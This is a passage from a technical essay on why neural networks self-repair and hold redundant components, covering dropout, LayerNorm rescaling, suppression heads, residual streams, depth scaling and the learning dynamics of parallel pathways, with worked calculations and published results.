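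The theorem can't be correct as stated. Dropping half the coordinates of an evenly spread vector and rescaling it to its original length reduces its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to about 0.71, however many coordinates it has. But this reduction is the same for every token, so it doesn't change which token scores highest. Only the remaining random error shrinks as the vector is spread more widely, and that is enough for the argument about dropout. Chen's translation experiments don't test this argument, because they remove the smallest coordinates instead of random ones.

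### What dropout removes from a transformer

The calculation assumes that dropout can remove everything a carrier contributes. In a transformer, dropout usually zeroes individual coordinates of the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. An attention head writes to hundreds of coordinates, so it loses some of its output at each step but almost never all of it.

Dropout also removes the same coordinates from every head in a layer, because the layer usually adds the heads' outputs together before applying dropout. Two copies of a head in one layer then give no more protection against dropout than a single head with twice the output. Copies in different layers do give more protection, because each layer drops its own random set of coordinates.

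Many transformers also apply dropout to the attention weights, which set how much a head takes from each earlier position. Dropping these weights is much closer to ablating a head. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. If dropout zeroes that weight, the head loses most of what it would have copied. Dropout acts independently on each head's weights, so another head can still supply the name, even one in the same layer.

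Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout caused GPT-2 small's backup heads, but they didn't test this or distinguish between the two forms of dropout.

### Self-repair without dropout

The main evidence against their proposal is that the Chinchilla model self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout. It was also trained without stochastic depth or layer dropout, which skip whole layers at random and so resemble the ablations more closely than dropout does. McGrath and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis.

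Self-repair in a model trained without dropout disproves the claim that self-repair requires dropout, but it doesn't show that dropout has no effect. Dropout could still have created some of the backups in GPT-2 small, or strengthened backups that would have formed anyway. Comparing how well the two models repair themselves wouldn't isolate the effect of dropout, because they also differ in size, training data and architecture, and the researchers removed heads in one and whole layers in the other.

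Without dropout, something else has to produce the compensation. One candidate is weight decay, which, like dropout, penalizes squared weights, so the penalty is lower when units share a contribution. McGrath and colleagues conjectured another cause, accidental breakage during training. Some self-repair, however, can arise without any training pressure.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, and tested the models on ordinary text instead of a single task. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, though it was incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. In Pythia-1B, it occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later head or MLP block to compensate for them.

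The explanation for those last-layer heads is LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its logits. It divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, the correct token's logit changes by

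$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of the −0.5 that the direct effect predicts. More than a third of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no component took over the head's job.

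Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text amplified the rest of the residual stream on 91% of those tokens, and replacing it with zero did so on all of them.

GPT-2 small also has another source of self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied two heads that lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads attend less to the name and lower its logit less, which explains 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads do the opposite and attend more to the name after the removal. Dropout may have encouraged the backup heads' behaviour, but weaker suppression accounts for a good part of the effect that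 Wang and colleagues wanted to explain.

### Toy models with more features than units

Since self-repair can have other sources, the best way to learn what dropout does is to train the same network with different amounts of it. Two informal studies did this with a very small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's study of superposition. The network compresses a list of artificial features into fewer hidden units and then tries to reconstruct the list:

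$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

In *Superposition and Dropout*, Pona (2023) added dropout to the hidden units at a rate of 0.4. Without dropout, a network with two hidden units and very sparse data (where most features are absent from any one input) represented all five features in a regular pentagon. With dropout, it represented at most four features, in two opposite pairs, each aligned with one of the units. Dropout also reduced superposition on sparse data in larger networks with 20 features and five units.

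The earlier example of three features sharing two units shows why dropout would do this. Suppose the input contains only the second feature, which points along (−0.5, 0.87). Its overlap with the third feature, which points along (−0.5, −0.87), is normally −0.5. ReLU turns this into zero, so the network reconstructs only the second feature. If the second unit drops out, the hidden activity becomes (−0.5, 0). This removes the cancellation between units that superposition relies on, so the second and third features both score 0.25 before rescaling, and the output no longer shows which one was present.

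Dropout also made the networks reconstruct their inputs less well. To check whether this alone explained the result, Pona trained a network without dropout and stopped when its performance matched that of the network with dropout. The network without dropout still had much more superposition. A dropout rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results, and extra training didn't close the performance gap.

The exception was when most features were present at once and differed in importance. Dropout then led the network to represent the less important ones weakly, which slightly increased superposition. The overall trend is also hard to measure precisely. Pona estimated how many dimensions each feature uses by dividing the number of hidden units by the sum of the squared weights. The hedging described above shrinks the weights, so it would increase this estimate even if the features kept the same directions.

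Less superposition doesn't necessarily mean more redundancy. With dropout, Pona's features lined up with individual units, so each depended on a single unit and had no copy. These networks had fewer units than features, which left no room to spread the work, since a second unit for one feature would have come at the expense of another.

*Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* reports that, for sparse features of equal importance, the effect of dropout depended on its rate. Low rates moved features away from the unit axes, so that several units shared each feature, while rates above about 50% aligned features with single units.

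The penalty formula explains the behaviour at low dropout rates. A feature that lies diagonally between two units gets half its reconstructed value through each, which halves the penalty. The formula doesn't predict the alignment at high rates, because it treats each feature separately. A likely cause of the alignment is interference between features. Two features on opposite diagonals don't overlap in the intact network, but they do when one unit is dropped, whereas features on separate axes never overlap.

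The toy models therefore support the claim that training can respond to dropout by spreading a feature, but only under some conditions. Large networks may have more room for copies of a feature. A reader of Pona's post suggested that dropout might reduce superposition within each MLP block while producing redundancy between blocks. Testing this would require a network with more than one hidden layer.

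### Duplicate weights in an image network

Research on compressing networks gives more direct evidence about copies. *RED* (Yvinec, Cord and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that merges units with identical incoming weights and adds up their outgoing weights, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

Trained units are almost never identical, so the researchers first round the weights. They look for values around which a layer's weights cluster, then move each weight to the peak of its cluster. If weights cluster around 0.3 and −0.1, a unit with weights (0.31, −0.12) and another with (0.29, −0.10) both become (0.3, −0.1) and count as duplicates. In a 56-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, merging exact duplicates removed no parameters before rounding and 58% after. The rounding moved the logits by 0.75 on average, while the average gap between the two highest logits was about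 10.4.

The researchers then retrained this network with different dropout rates on its last layer, running each experiment ten times. The average share of parameters they could remove by merging exact duplicates rose substantially with the dropout rate, though the results varied a lot between runs. They had expected dropout to reduce redundancy, because it was originally designed to stop units from depending on particular other units.

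The result surprised them, but the penalty formula predicts it, especially in the last layer, where units feed almost directly into the logits. Because dropout can remove the other units a unit works with, each unit has to be useful by itself, and two such units may well end up doing the same thing.

The effect was smaller when the researchers also merged units that were similar but not identical, and it disappeared when they added a step that splits each layer's filters into simpler ones. Dropout may therefore have made similar units more alike without adding much redundancy overall. But the full method already removed about 85% of this network's parameters without lowering its accuracy, which left little room for a difference to show.

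If dropout leaves many units with weights close to zero, rounding can make them identical even though they do almost nothing. An increase in duplicates could then mean more nearly inactive units instead of more copies. Removing the duplicates one at a time and then together, while recording the logits, would help to distinguish the two.

Dropout affects other measures of redundancy in image networks differently. Morcos and colleagues found that digit classifiers lost little accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training. But Casper and colleagues found that dropout had only a small effect on the number of prunable units.

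### Language models trained with and without dropout

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compares language models trained from scratch with different amounts of dropout. The models were BERT-base, which learns by filling in hidden words, and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which learn by predicting the next word. Dropout is mainly a way to prevent overfitting, but each model went through its training text only once, so it had little opportunity to overfit.

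The models trained without dropout predicted text better. They also did better at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training, which other researchers had recently proposed, was also worse than using none.

These results are consistent with dropout producing duplicate units, since a unit that copies another can't store anything new. But dropout also adds noise to training and encourages hedging, and either could lower performance without any copying.

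The researchers also tested how easily they could change facts stored in the BERT models, using two editing methods. MEND trains small helper networks to turn the gradient for a correction into a change in the model's weights, while ReFT changes the model's internal activations without changing its weights. MEND worked slightly better on models trained without dropout, and ReFT worked equally well on models trained with or without dropout.

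Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can change one copy and leave the others intact. The result for ReFT fits this explanation if the edited activations come after the copies have combined. However, the difference with MEND was small, and they tested editing only on BERT. Dropout could also make gradients less useful for editing for reasons unrelated to copies.

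The researchers didn't count copies, ablate components or measure self-repair, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to edit a fact in a model and then check whether components that the edit didn't change still support the old answer.

Liu and colleagues also note that developers generally don't use dropout when training large language models. Even if dropout contributed to redundancy in GPT-2 small, it can't explain most of the redundancy in large models trained without it.

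A literature search found no study that trains matched language models with and without dropout and measures self-repair in both. Most research on self-repair uses models that other people trained. For example, Gong and colleagues extended their method for finding backups to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, adding the heads it identified to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding the same number of random heads. But they didn't vary how the models were trained, so their results can't show where the backups came from.

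Pairs of models like those Liu and colleagues trained would make a good starting point. Researchers could remove the main heads for a task from both models, with and without freezing the later heads, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. They would also need to freeze the LayerNorm factor and train several copies of each model. Because dropout makes the loss worse, they would need to compare models with similar loss.

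Testing the two forms of dropout separately would also be useful. If the dropout hypothesis is right, dropout on attention weights should produce more backup heads than dropout on a layer's combined output, because only attention dropout regularly removes most of one head's contribution while leaving the other heads in its layer intact.

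## What the additive residual stream contributes

Dropout can't explain redundancy in models trained without it, but nearly all of those models have a residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there. This could explain both why a trained network still works when a layer is removed and why several layers learn to do similar work.

### A sum of layer outputs

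Let $f_l$ be everything that layer $l$ adds. With $L$ layers, the final stream is

$$z^{L} = z^{0} + f_1 + f_2 + \cdots + f_L$$

Removing layer 5 deletes only its own term, $f_5$, from the sum in the residual stream. The terms from later layers may change because their input now lacks $f_5$, but most of that input is the same as before. In a network without skip connections, layer 6 receives only the output of layer 5, so removing layer 5 changes layer 6's entire input.

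This argument needs more than additivity, because removing a layer is harmless only if the term it adds is small next to the rest of the stream and later layers don't rely on it. A plain network can also be written as a sum, since a layer that turns $x$ into some $g(x)$ of the same size adds $g(x) - x$ to $x$. Residual networks differ in that their layers usually add little at the start of training, and many still add little at the end. GPT-2 small's first MLP block writes to the same stream as the others, yet it is the only MLP block whose removal harmed the name task.

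The skip path also carries the error signal back to each layer during training. If $J_k$ describes how layer $k$'s output changes when its input changes, the signal that reaches layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z^{l}} = \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z^{L}}\,(I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_{l+1})$$

Each $I$ comes from the skip path. When the $J$s are small, the product stays close to $I$, so every layer gets nearly the same signal. Without skip connections, only the $J$s remain and the signal changes at every layer. Even small $J$s build up over many layers, so neighbouring layers get the most similar signals, which differ by a single factor of $(I + J)$.

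Suppose the output is 1 too low, and three layers that start from zero can each add to it directly. They get the same gradient and take the same steps, so each ends up adding a third. Training has produced three parallel copies, even though one layer could have supplied the whole correction with the same loss.

### Deleting layers from image networks

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) compared a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks to a plain 15-layer VGG network. Both classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They deleted one residual block at a time, keeping its skip connection, and one VGG layer at a time, connecting the layers on either side.

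Deleting any VGG layer reduced accuracy to chance, whereas deleting most residual blocks had no noticeable effect. Deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect. A 66-block residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of them. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

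Half the paths is still a lot to lose, so the count alone doesn't explain why accuracy barely changes. Their answer is that the paths that matter are short, and short paths are more likely to avoid the deleted blocks. After $d$ deletions, the share of paths through $x$ blocks that survives is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, 10% of those through 10, and 0.04% of those through 27, the most common length. The researchers measured how much gradient reached the input along paths of each length. Almost all of it came along paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which kept the paths to roughly that length. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

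Deleting 10 blocks raised the error to about 20%, and deleting 20 did severe damage. The error rose smoothly, as it would in an ensemble (a group of networks that average their predictions) losing members one by one. Reordering blocks also raised the error smoothly. Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths don't depend strongly on one another.

Deleting or swapping blocks can do little harm even if no two blocks compute the same thing. If each block makes a small, different improvement, deleting one does little damage, but deleting many does a lot. Swapping two blocks can also be nearly harmless because each makes only a small change. For example, if two linear layers each change the stream by at most 10%, reversing their order changes the result by at most 2%, however different the layers are. The experiments also measured errors instead of logits, so a deletion could have reduced the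 margin without changing the answer.

The comparison with VGG has another weakness, since one of 54 blocks is a smaller part of a network than one of 15 layers. *RedTest* (2024) also compares networks of different depths. It gives a 56-layer residual network a structural redundancy score of 140.77 and a 19-layer VGG network a score of 20.39. Comparing networks of equal depth would isolate the effect of the skip connections.

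In one closely matched comparison, Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with stochastic depth, a method related to dropout that skips random blocks during training, and repeated the deletions. This network was only slightly more resilient than the ordinary one, mainly at the blocks that shrink the image, so training with skipped blocks added little to the tolerance that the ordinary residual network already had.

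### Self-repair from normalization

The last-layer heads in Pythia-1B showed that LayerNorm can restore part of a lost logit even when no other component has compensated, because it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Suppose the stream has 5 along the direction of the right answer and 12 perpendicular to it, so its length is 13. Ignoring constants, the answer's logit is 5/13 = 0.385. A head that wrote 3 along that direction and 4 perpendicular to it has a direct effect of 3/13 = 0.231, so removing it would leave 0.154 if the length stayed at 13.

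The remaining stream is (2, 8), with a length of only 8.25, and the logit is 2/8.25 = 0.243. The shorter length alone has restored 38% of the head's direct effect. How much it restores depends heavily on what the head wrote across the answer direction:

| Head's output | Stream after removal | Length | Answer's logit | Direct effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2, 8) | 8.25 | 0.243 | 38% |
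| (3, 0) | (2, 12) | 12.17 | 0.164 | 5% |
| (3, −4) | (2, 16) | 16.12 | 0.124 | −13% |

All three heads have the same direct effect. The last head was cancelling part of the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream longer and the logit falls further than expected.

Rescaling multiplies the logits of all tokens by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. It restores some of the model's confidence but none of the information the head supplied.

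Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in three GPT-2 models, three Pythia models, and Llama-7B. Their figure of about 30% for LayerNorm is a rough average over tokens. For each token, they divided the amount that LayerNorm restored by the head's direct effect, then limited the result to between 0% and 100%. The average would be the same whether LayerNorm restored 30% of the effect on every token or all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the rest. They acknowledge this ambiguity and treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise share.

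The measured effect of removing a head also depends on the ablation method. In Pythia-160M, setting one last-layer head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. No head or MLP block came after it, so only LayerNorm could have caused the increase. Keeping the LayerNorm scaling factor fixed during an ablation removes this effect.

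### Self-repair from weaker suppression

Weaker suppression also produces self-repair without a spare component, as in the Chinchilla model's late MLP blocks and GPT-2 small's copy suppression heads. McGrath and colleagues call the MLP blocks' suppression "erasure" and suggest that it may help manage what the residual stream holds.

Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual units. They removed a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens on which that block repaired the most. The unit responsible for the most repair usually had a negative direct effect before the removal and a less negative one afterwards, a pattern they call anti-erasure. The block as a whole almost always had a positive direct effect on the correct token, so its total alone would not have revealed the suppression by individual units.

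A few units could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 units in each MLP block, the single most helpful unit restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But picking the best of 11,008 units separately for each token will find large values even if many units are only fluctuating at random. Rushing and Nanda found that around 40% of units changed a little and largely cancelled one another out, so the top few units can contribute more repair than all the units combined.

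The most helpful units also varied from one text to another. For the Pythia-160M head, no unit was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. This is hard to reconcile with a small set of units dedicated to backing up the head, and fits better with many units that each suppress particular kinds of token.

Self-repair was just as irregular. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. For two of them, the head's direct effect on a token barely predicted how far the logit fell when they removed the head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution and the prediction improved. A component that always subtracted a fixed share would restore the same fraction every time, so simple suppression can't be the whole explanation.

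Normalization and suppression don't account for everything. When Gong and colleagues held GPT-2 small's backup heads at their original outputs, removing the name movers did about three times as much damage. Some heads do contribute more after an ablation, and the additive stream suggests why.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss an older idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that the stream holds a running prediction of the next token that each layer updates to reduce the remaining error. Many components can do a given task, and the first one to detect that it hasn't been done does it and marks it as finished. If an ablation removes that component, the task isn't marked as finished, so a later component does it.

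A component that is dormant on one kind of sentence may be active on others, where training can shape it. This would help explain how dormant backups form even though the loss can't shape a component that never acts. When Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on more general text, they saw its backup name movers copying names in the intact model. The same ability could serve as a backup on sentences about Mary and John without any ablation during training.

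In another experiment, the backup heads started copying names when their input was replaced with the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually remove. However, the swap bypasses every attention head and MLP block between the two groups, so it changes far more than that signal.

In a further test, researchers added a head's own output to the stream before that head read it. The hypothesis that heads mark tasks as finished predicts that a head will then contribute less. One head in GPT-2 medium did so, and the reduction grew in proportion to how much of its output they added. Other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis does not predict, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

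Iterative inference probably describes some tasks in a model and not others, since some components don't fit it at all. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads and previous-token heads didn't seem to be self-repaired. GPT-2 small keeps some copying ability without its induction heads, but this doesn't contradict their observation, because the ability could have come from copies that were already active.

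### How language models use their depth

If layers make successive small corrections, adding layers should mostly produce more corrections, each of them smaller. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found much of this pattern in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems.

Researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, yet it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. Most of these later layers therefore add to the same prediction independently of one another, as the additive picture would suggest.

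Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model resembled the middle of the other. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers instead of using the extra layers for new kinds.

One cause of redundancy may be the growth of the residual stream. Most language models use pre-norm, which normalizes the input to each layer's computation but doesn't shrink the stream itself. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest, the stream has length 2 after 4 layers, and the next layer turns it by 27 degrees. After 64 layers it has length 8, and the next layer turns it by only 7 degrees. Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out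 that weight decay discourages this.

A controlled experiment supports the link between redundancy and depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that individual layers in the deeper models had less influence on later ones and were more interchangeable. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in 26 protein models trained with several different objectives, where a subset of layers did much of the useful computation. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports underused depth across model sizes and training strategies. But these studies didn't remove the skip connections, so they can't show that the residual stream caused the pattern.

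Similar layers may also be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and attributes this to averaging. Suppose $n$ layers each supply $1/n$ of a correction, with independent random errors of standard deviation $\sigma/n$. The variance of the total error is

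$$n \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Going from 4 layers to 16 cuts the expected squared error to a quarter, even though every layer approximates the same correction. If this explanation is right, near-copies persist partly because they lower the loss. The explanation requires their errors to be at least partly independent, since exact copies would have identical errors, which averaging would not reduce.

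Layers that look dispensable on one test may matter on another. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing layers reduces how much models gain from using more computation on an answer. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers hardly affected its score on general knowledge questions but made it worse at mathematics.

### Changing the skip path

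A more direct test is to change how layers connect and see whether they divide the work differently. Dorovatas, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2025), in *Auto-Compressing Networks*, removed the skip connections between layers and connected every layer directly to the output instead:

$$x_i = f_i(x_{i-1}), \qquad y = \sum_{i=0}^{L} x_i$$

The output is still a sum of layer outputs, and the error still reaches each layer directly. But each layer now reads only the previous layer's output, not a running total.

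They first trained three-layer linear networks to double a number, with one weight per layer. The two designs had to solve

$$\text{residual: } (1+w_1)(1+w_2)(1+w_3) = 2$$

$$\text{auto-compressing: } 1 + w_1 + w_1w_2 + w_1w_2w_3 = 2$$

Setting $w_1 = 1$ and the other weights to zero solves both. Over 1,000 runs, the residual network's first weight varied widely around 0.26, the value at which all three layers contribute equally. The auto-compressing network usually ended near $w_1 = 0.9$, $w_2 = 0.11$ and $w_3 = 0$.

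This difference comes from the gradients. When all weights are near zero, increasing any of the residual network's weights raises the output by the same amount. In the auto-compressing network, $w_2$ has an effect only once $w_1$ has grown, and $w_3$ only once both have. By then the first layer has removed most of the error. To share the work, the layers therefore need a useful input from the start as well as the same error signal. The residual stream provides that input.

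The two toy networks also respond differently to losing a layer. Deleting any one layer of the evenly shared residual network lowers its output from 2 to about 1.59. In the auto-compressing network, deleting the third layer changes nothing, while deleting the first leaves the output at 1, the same as if the network had learned nothing. The new wiring reduces the work that layers share, but it increases the number of layers that can be pruned.

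Larger networks showed the same concentration. A 12-layer auto-compressing image transformer reached its best accuracy on ImageNet using its first 6 layers, while the residual version needed all 12. Their final accuracies were almost identical, at 70.76% and 70.74%, but the auto-compressing network trained for 700 passes through the data instead of 300. On three language tasks, an auto-compressing version of BERT matched the residual one with about 75% fewer layers, but it needed two passes through its original training text, instead of one, to reach the same loss.

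These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers removed the top layers and applied the final classifier to the output of the remaining ones. Auto-compressing networks train every layer to contribute directly to that classifier's input, whereas a residual network's middle layers may hold useful information that the classifier can't use until later layers convert it. Deleting single layers from both trained networks would be a better test of redundancy.

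Other changes keep the residual stream but are meant to give later layers more influence. Sun and colleagues proposed one such change, LayerNorm scaling, in 2025. It divides the normalized input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$ (*IMU-1*, 2026), so layer 16 receives its input at a quarter of the usual size. The scaling is intended to keep the stream from growing so fast that later additions hardly matter.

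LayerNorm scaling doesn't reliably improve very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models of up to 512 layers and found that it made the loss worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers but were worse at 512. The paper's own method, which also changes how layers combine, had the lowest loss throughout and improved almost steadily up to 512 layers, though the result at that depth comes from a single run. Continued improvement suggests that the extra layers were useful, but it doesn't show how much their computations overlapped.

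Changing the training schedule can also make later layers contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters that started shallow and gained layers during training. Their later layers contributed more than those of models trained at full depth from the start, even when both kinds had LayerNorm scaling. The residual stream alone therefore doesn't determine how much later layers contribute.

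Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams and learned mixing between them. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports that the features of adjacent layers were much less similar than in an ordinary residual model. This shows that the features change more between layers, but the layers could still duplicate as much work as before. High similarity doesn't prove that adjacent layers do the same work, either. If the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 orthogonal to the stream, the cosine similarity before and after is still 0.995, even though the added vector is entirely new.

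Attention residuals replace the equal weights of the ordinary stream with learned ones. In the version that *Depth Memory* (2026) describes, the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the starting vector, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and add up to 1. A layer can draw mainly on one earlier output and nearly ignore the rest. The Kimi team proposed this to prevent what they call dilution, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains as the shrinking share of the stream that belongs to any one layer.

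In *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), attention residuals lowered the loss from 2.814 to 2.785, which raises the typical probability of the correct next token by about 3%. The paper's own variant reached 2.739. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a smaller reduction, about 0.017, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) argue in *Delta Attention Residuals* that the standard method still attends to running totals, which overlap heavily, and that attending to the change each layer makes works better. Their version lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 1.7% to 8.2% in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. However, *Depth Memory* describes the standard method as already using separate layer outputs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from replacing running totals with layer changes.

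A literature search found no study that deleted layers or measured self-repair in matched models with and without attention residuals. The lower loss could come from less duplicated work or from better access to earlier layers' outputs. Better access might even make it easier for two layers to learn the same thing, because both could select the same input.

### Why layers would learn the same thing

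One objection is that additivity explains why a network tolerates duplicate layers and why they can form, but not why they do form. The example in which three layers each supplied a third of a correction does explain this, but only because it gave the layers identical starting points, identical inputs and nothing else to learn.

Relaxing any of these conditions weakens the result. Suppose two layers can make the same correction, but one receives an input twice as large. Its weight gets twice the gradient, and each change in that weight has twice the effect on the output, so its contribution grows four times as fast and ends up making 80% of the correction. If the layers also have other errors to fix, the slower one may be more useful if it learns something different.

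Averaging makes near-copies useful, and iterative inference explains how a component could learn a skill on some inputs and act as a backup on others, but neither guarantees that two layers will learn the same skill. Auto-compressing networks provide the best evidence that the residual stream increases sharing, because changing the connections changed how layers divided the work. But the exact calculation of that division comes from networks with three weights.

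Units can be redundant without a residual stream. Morcos and colleagues' digit classifiers had no skip connections and still tolerated the removal of many units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the units before it, so the contributions of units within a layer add together, and those units can share a correction. The residual stream lets whole layers do the same. In either case, how much a second unit or layer learns depends on how quickly the first one removes the error they share.

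## Many parallel solutions early in training

At the start of training, nothing in the network has reduced the error yet, so every pathway that could reduce it receives a gradient, even if another pathway is learning the same correction. Several pathways can therefore grow at once until their combined output is right, as with the three layers that each supplied a third of a correction.

If pathway $i$ contributes $s_i$ to an output that should be 1, the squared loss and its downhill slope are

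$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = 1 - \sum_j s_j$$

The slope is the remaining error, so it is the same for every pathway. It reaches zero when the pathways' contributions sum to 1, regardless of how much each one contributes.

Gradient descent adjusts weights rather than directly adjusting each pathway's contribution to the output. Most pathways consist of several parts whose effects multiply, so each part gets little gradient while the others are weak. A pathway that starts out slightly stronger can then improve much faster than the others and remove the error before they have learned much.

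### Two pathways with one target

A made-up example, which comes from no published study, shows how much this matters. The output is the sum of two pathways and should equal 1. Each pathway is a product of $d$ equal factors. The stronger pathway's factors start at $a = 0.10$ and the weaker one's at $b = 0.08$. With very small steps and a remaining error of $e = 1 - a^d - b^d$, the factors grow at the rates

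$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{d-1}e, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b^{d-1}e$$

If each pathway has one factor, both grow at the rate $e$. The gap between them stays at 0.02, so they finish at 0.51 and 0.49.

With two factors, the rates are $ae$ and $be$, so both pathways grow by the same percentage. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ stays at 1.25, and the ratio of the outputs stays at 1.25², or about 1.56. The final outputs are 0.61 and 0.39.

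With three factors, $a$ and $b$ grow at the rates $a^2e$ and $b^2e$, so $1/a$ and $1/b$ both fall at the rate $e$. They start at 10 and 12.5, so they stay 2.5 apart. Training ends when $1/a$ is about 1.008 and $1/b$ is about 3.508. The factors are then 0.992 and 0.285, and their cubes are 0.977 and 0.023.

| Factors per pathway | Starting outputs | What stays constant | Final shares |
|---|---|---|---|
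| 1 | 0.10 and 0.08 | the difference between the outputs | 51% and 49% |
| 2 | 0.01 and 0.0064 | the ratio of the outputs | 61% and 39% |
| 3 | 0.001 and 0.0005 | the difference between $1/a$ and $1/b$ | 98% and 2% |

Shallow pathways each contribute to the solution, whereas among deeper pathways one outgrows the others and dominates. Cubing the factors also gives the stronger pathway a larger initial lead, but that isn't the main reason for the lopsided result, since two-factor pathways that started from the same outputs as the three-factor ones would finish at 66% and 34%.

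The main reason is that a pathway's growth rate depends on its output $s$. The rate is $d\,s^{2-2/d}\,e$, so in percentage terms, small pathways grow faster than large ones when $d = 1$, at the same speed when $d = 2$, and more slowly when $d$ is 3 or more. In the three-factor race, the stronger pathway leads by 2 to 1 at the start, 11 to 1 when it has supplied an eighth of the target, and 42 to 1 at the end.

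The size of the initial weights also matters. If the three-factor pathways start at 0.5 and 0.4, they end up supplying about 76% and 24% of the output. If they start at 0.01 and 0.008, which is the same ratio, the weaker one supplies less than 0.01%.

### Theory of networks with several pathways

Researchers have studied the same mathematics in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear functions in between. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns very differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that its loss can plateau for a long time and then drop quickly.

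In *Learning Dynamics in Deep Networks with Multiple Pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice derived growth equations for several such chains of matrices in parallel. They found that each feature linking input to output concentrates more on one pathway when the pathways are deeper. Simulations with two common nonlinear functions, tanh and ReLU, showed the same pattern.

Different pathways can win for different features, so training may split the features among the pathways instead of leaving one active and the rest unused. Shi and colleagues cite AlexNet, an early image network whose two pathways ran on separate processors and learned different types of features.

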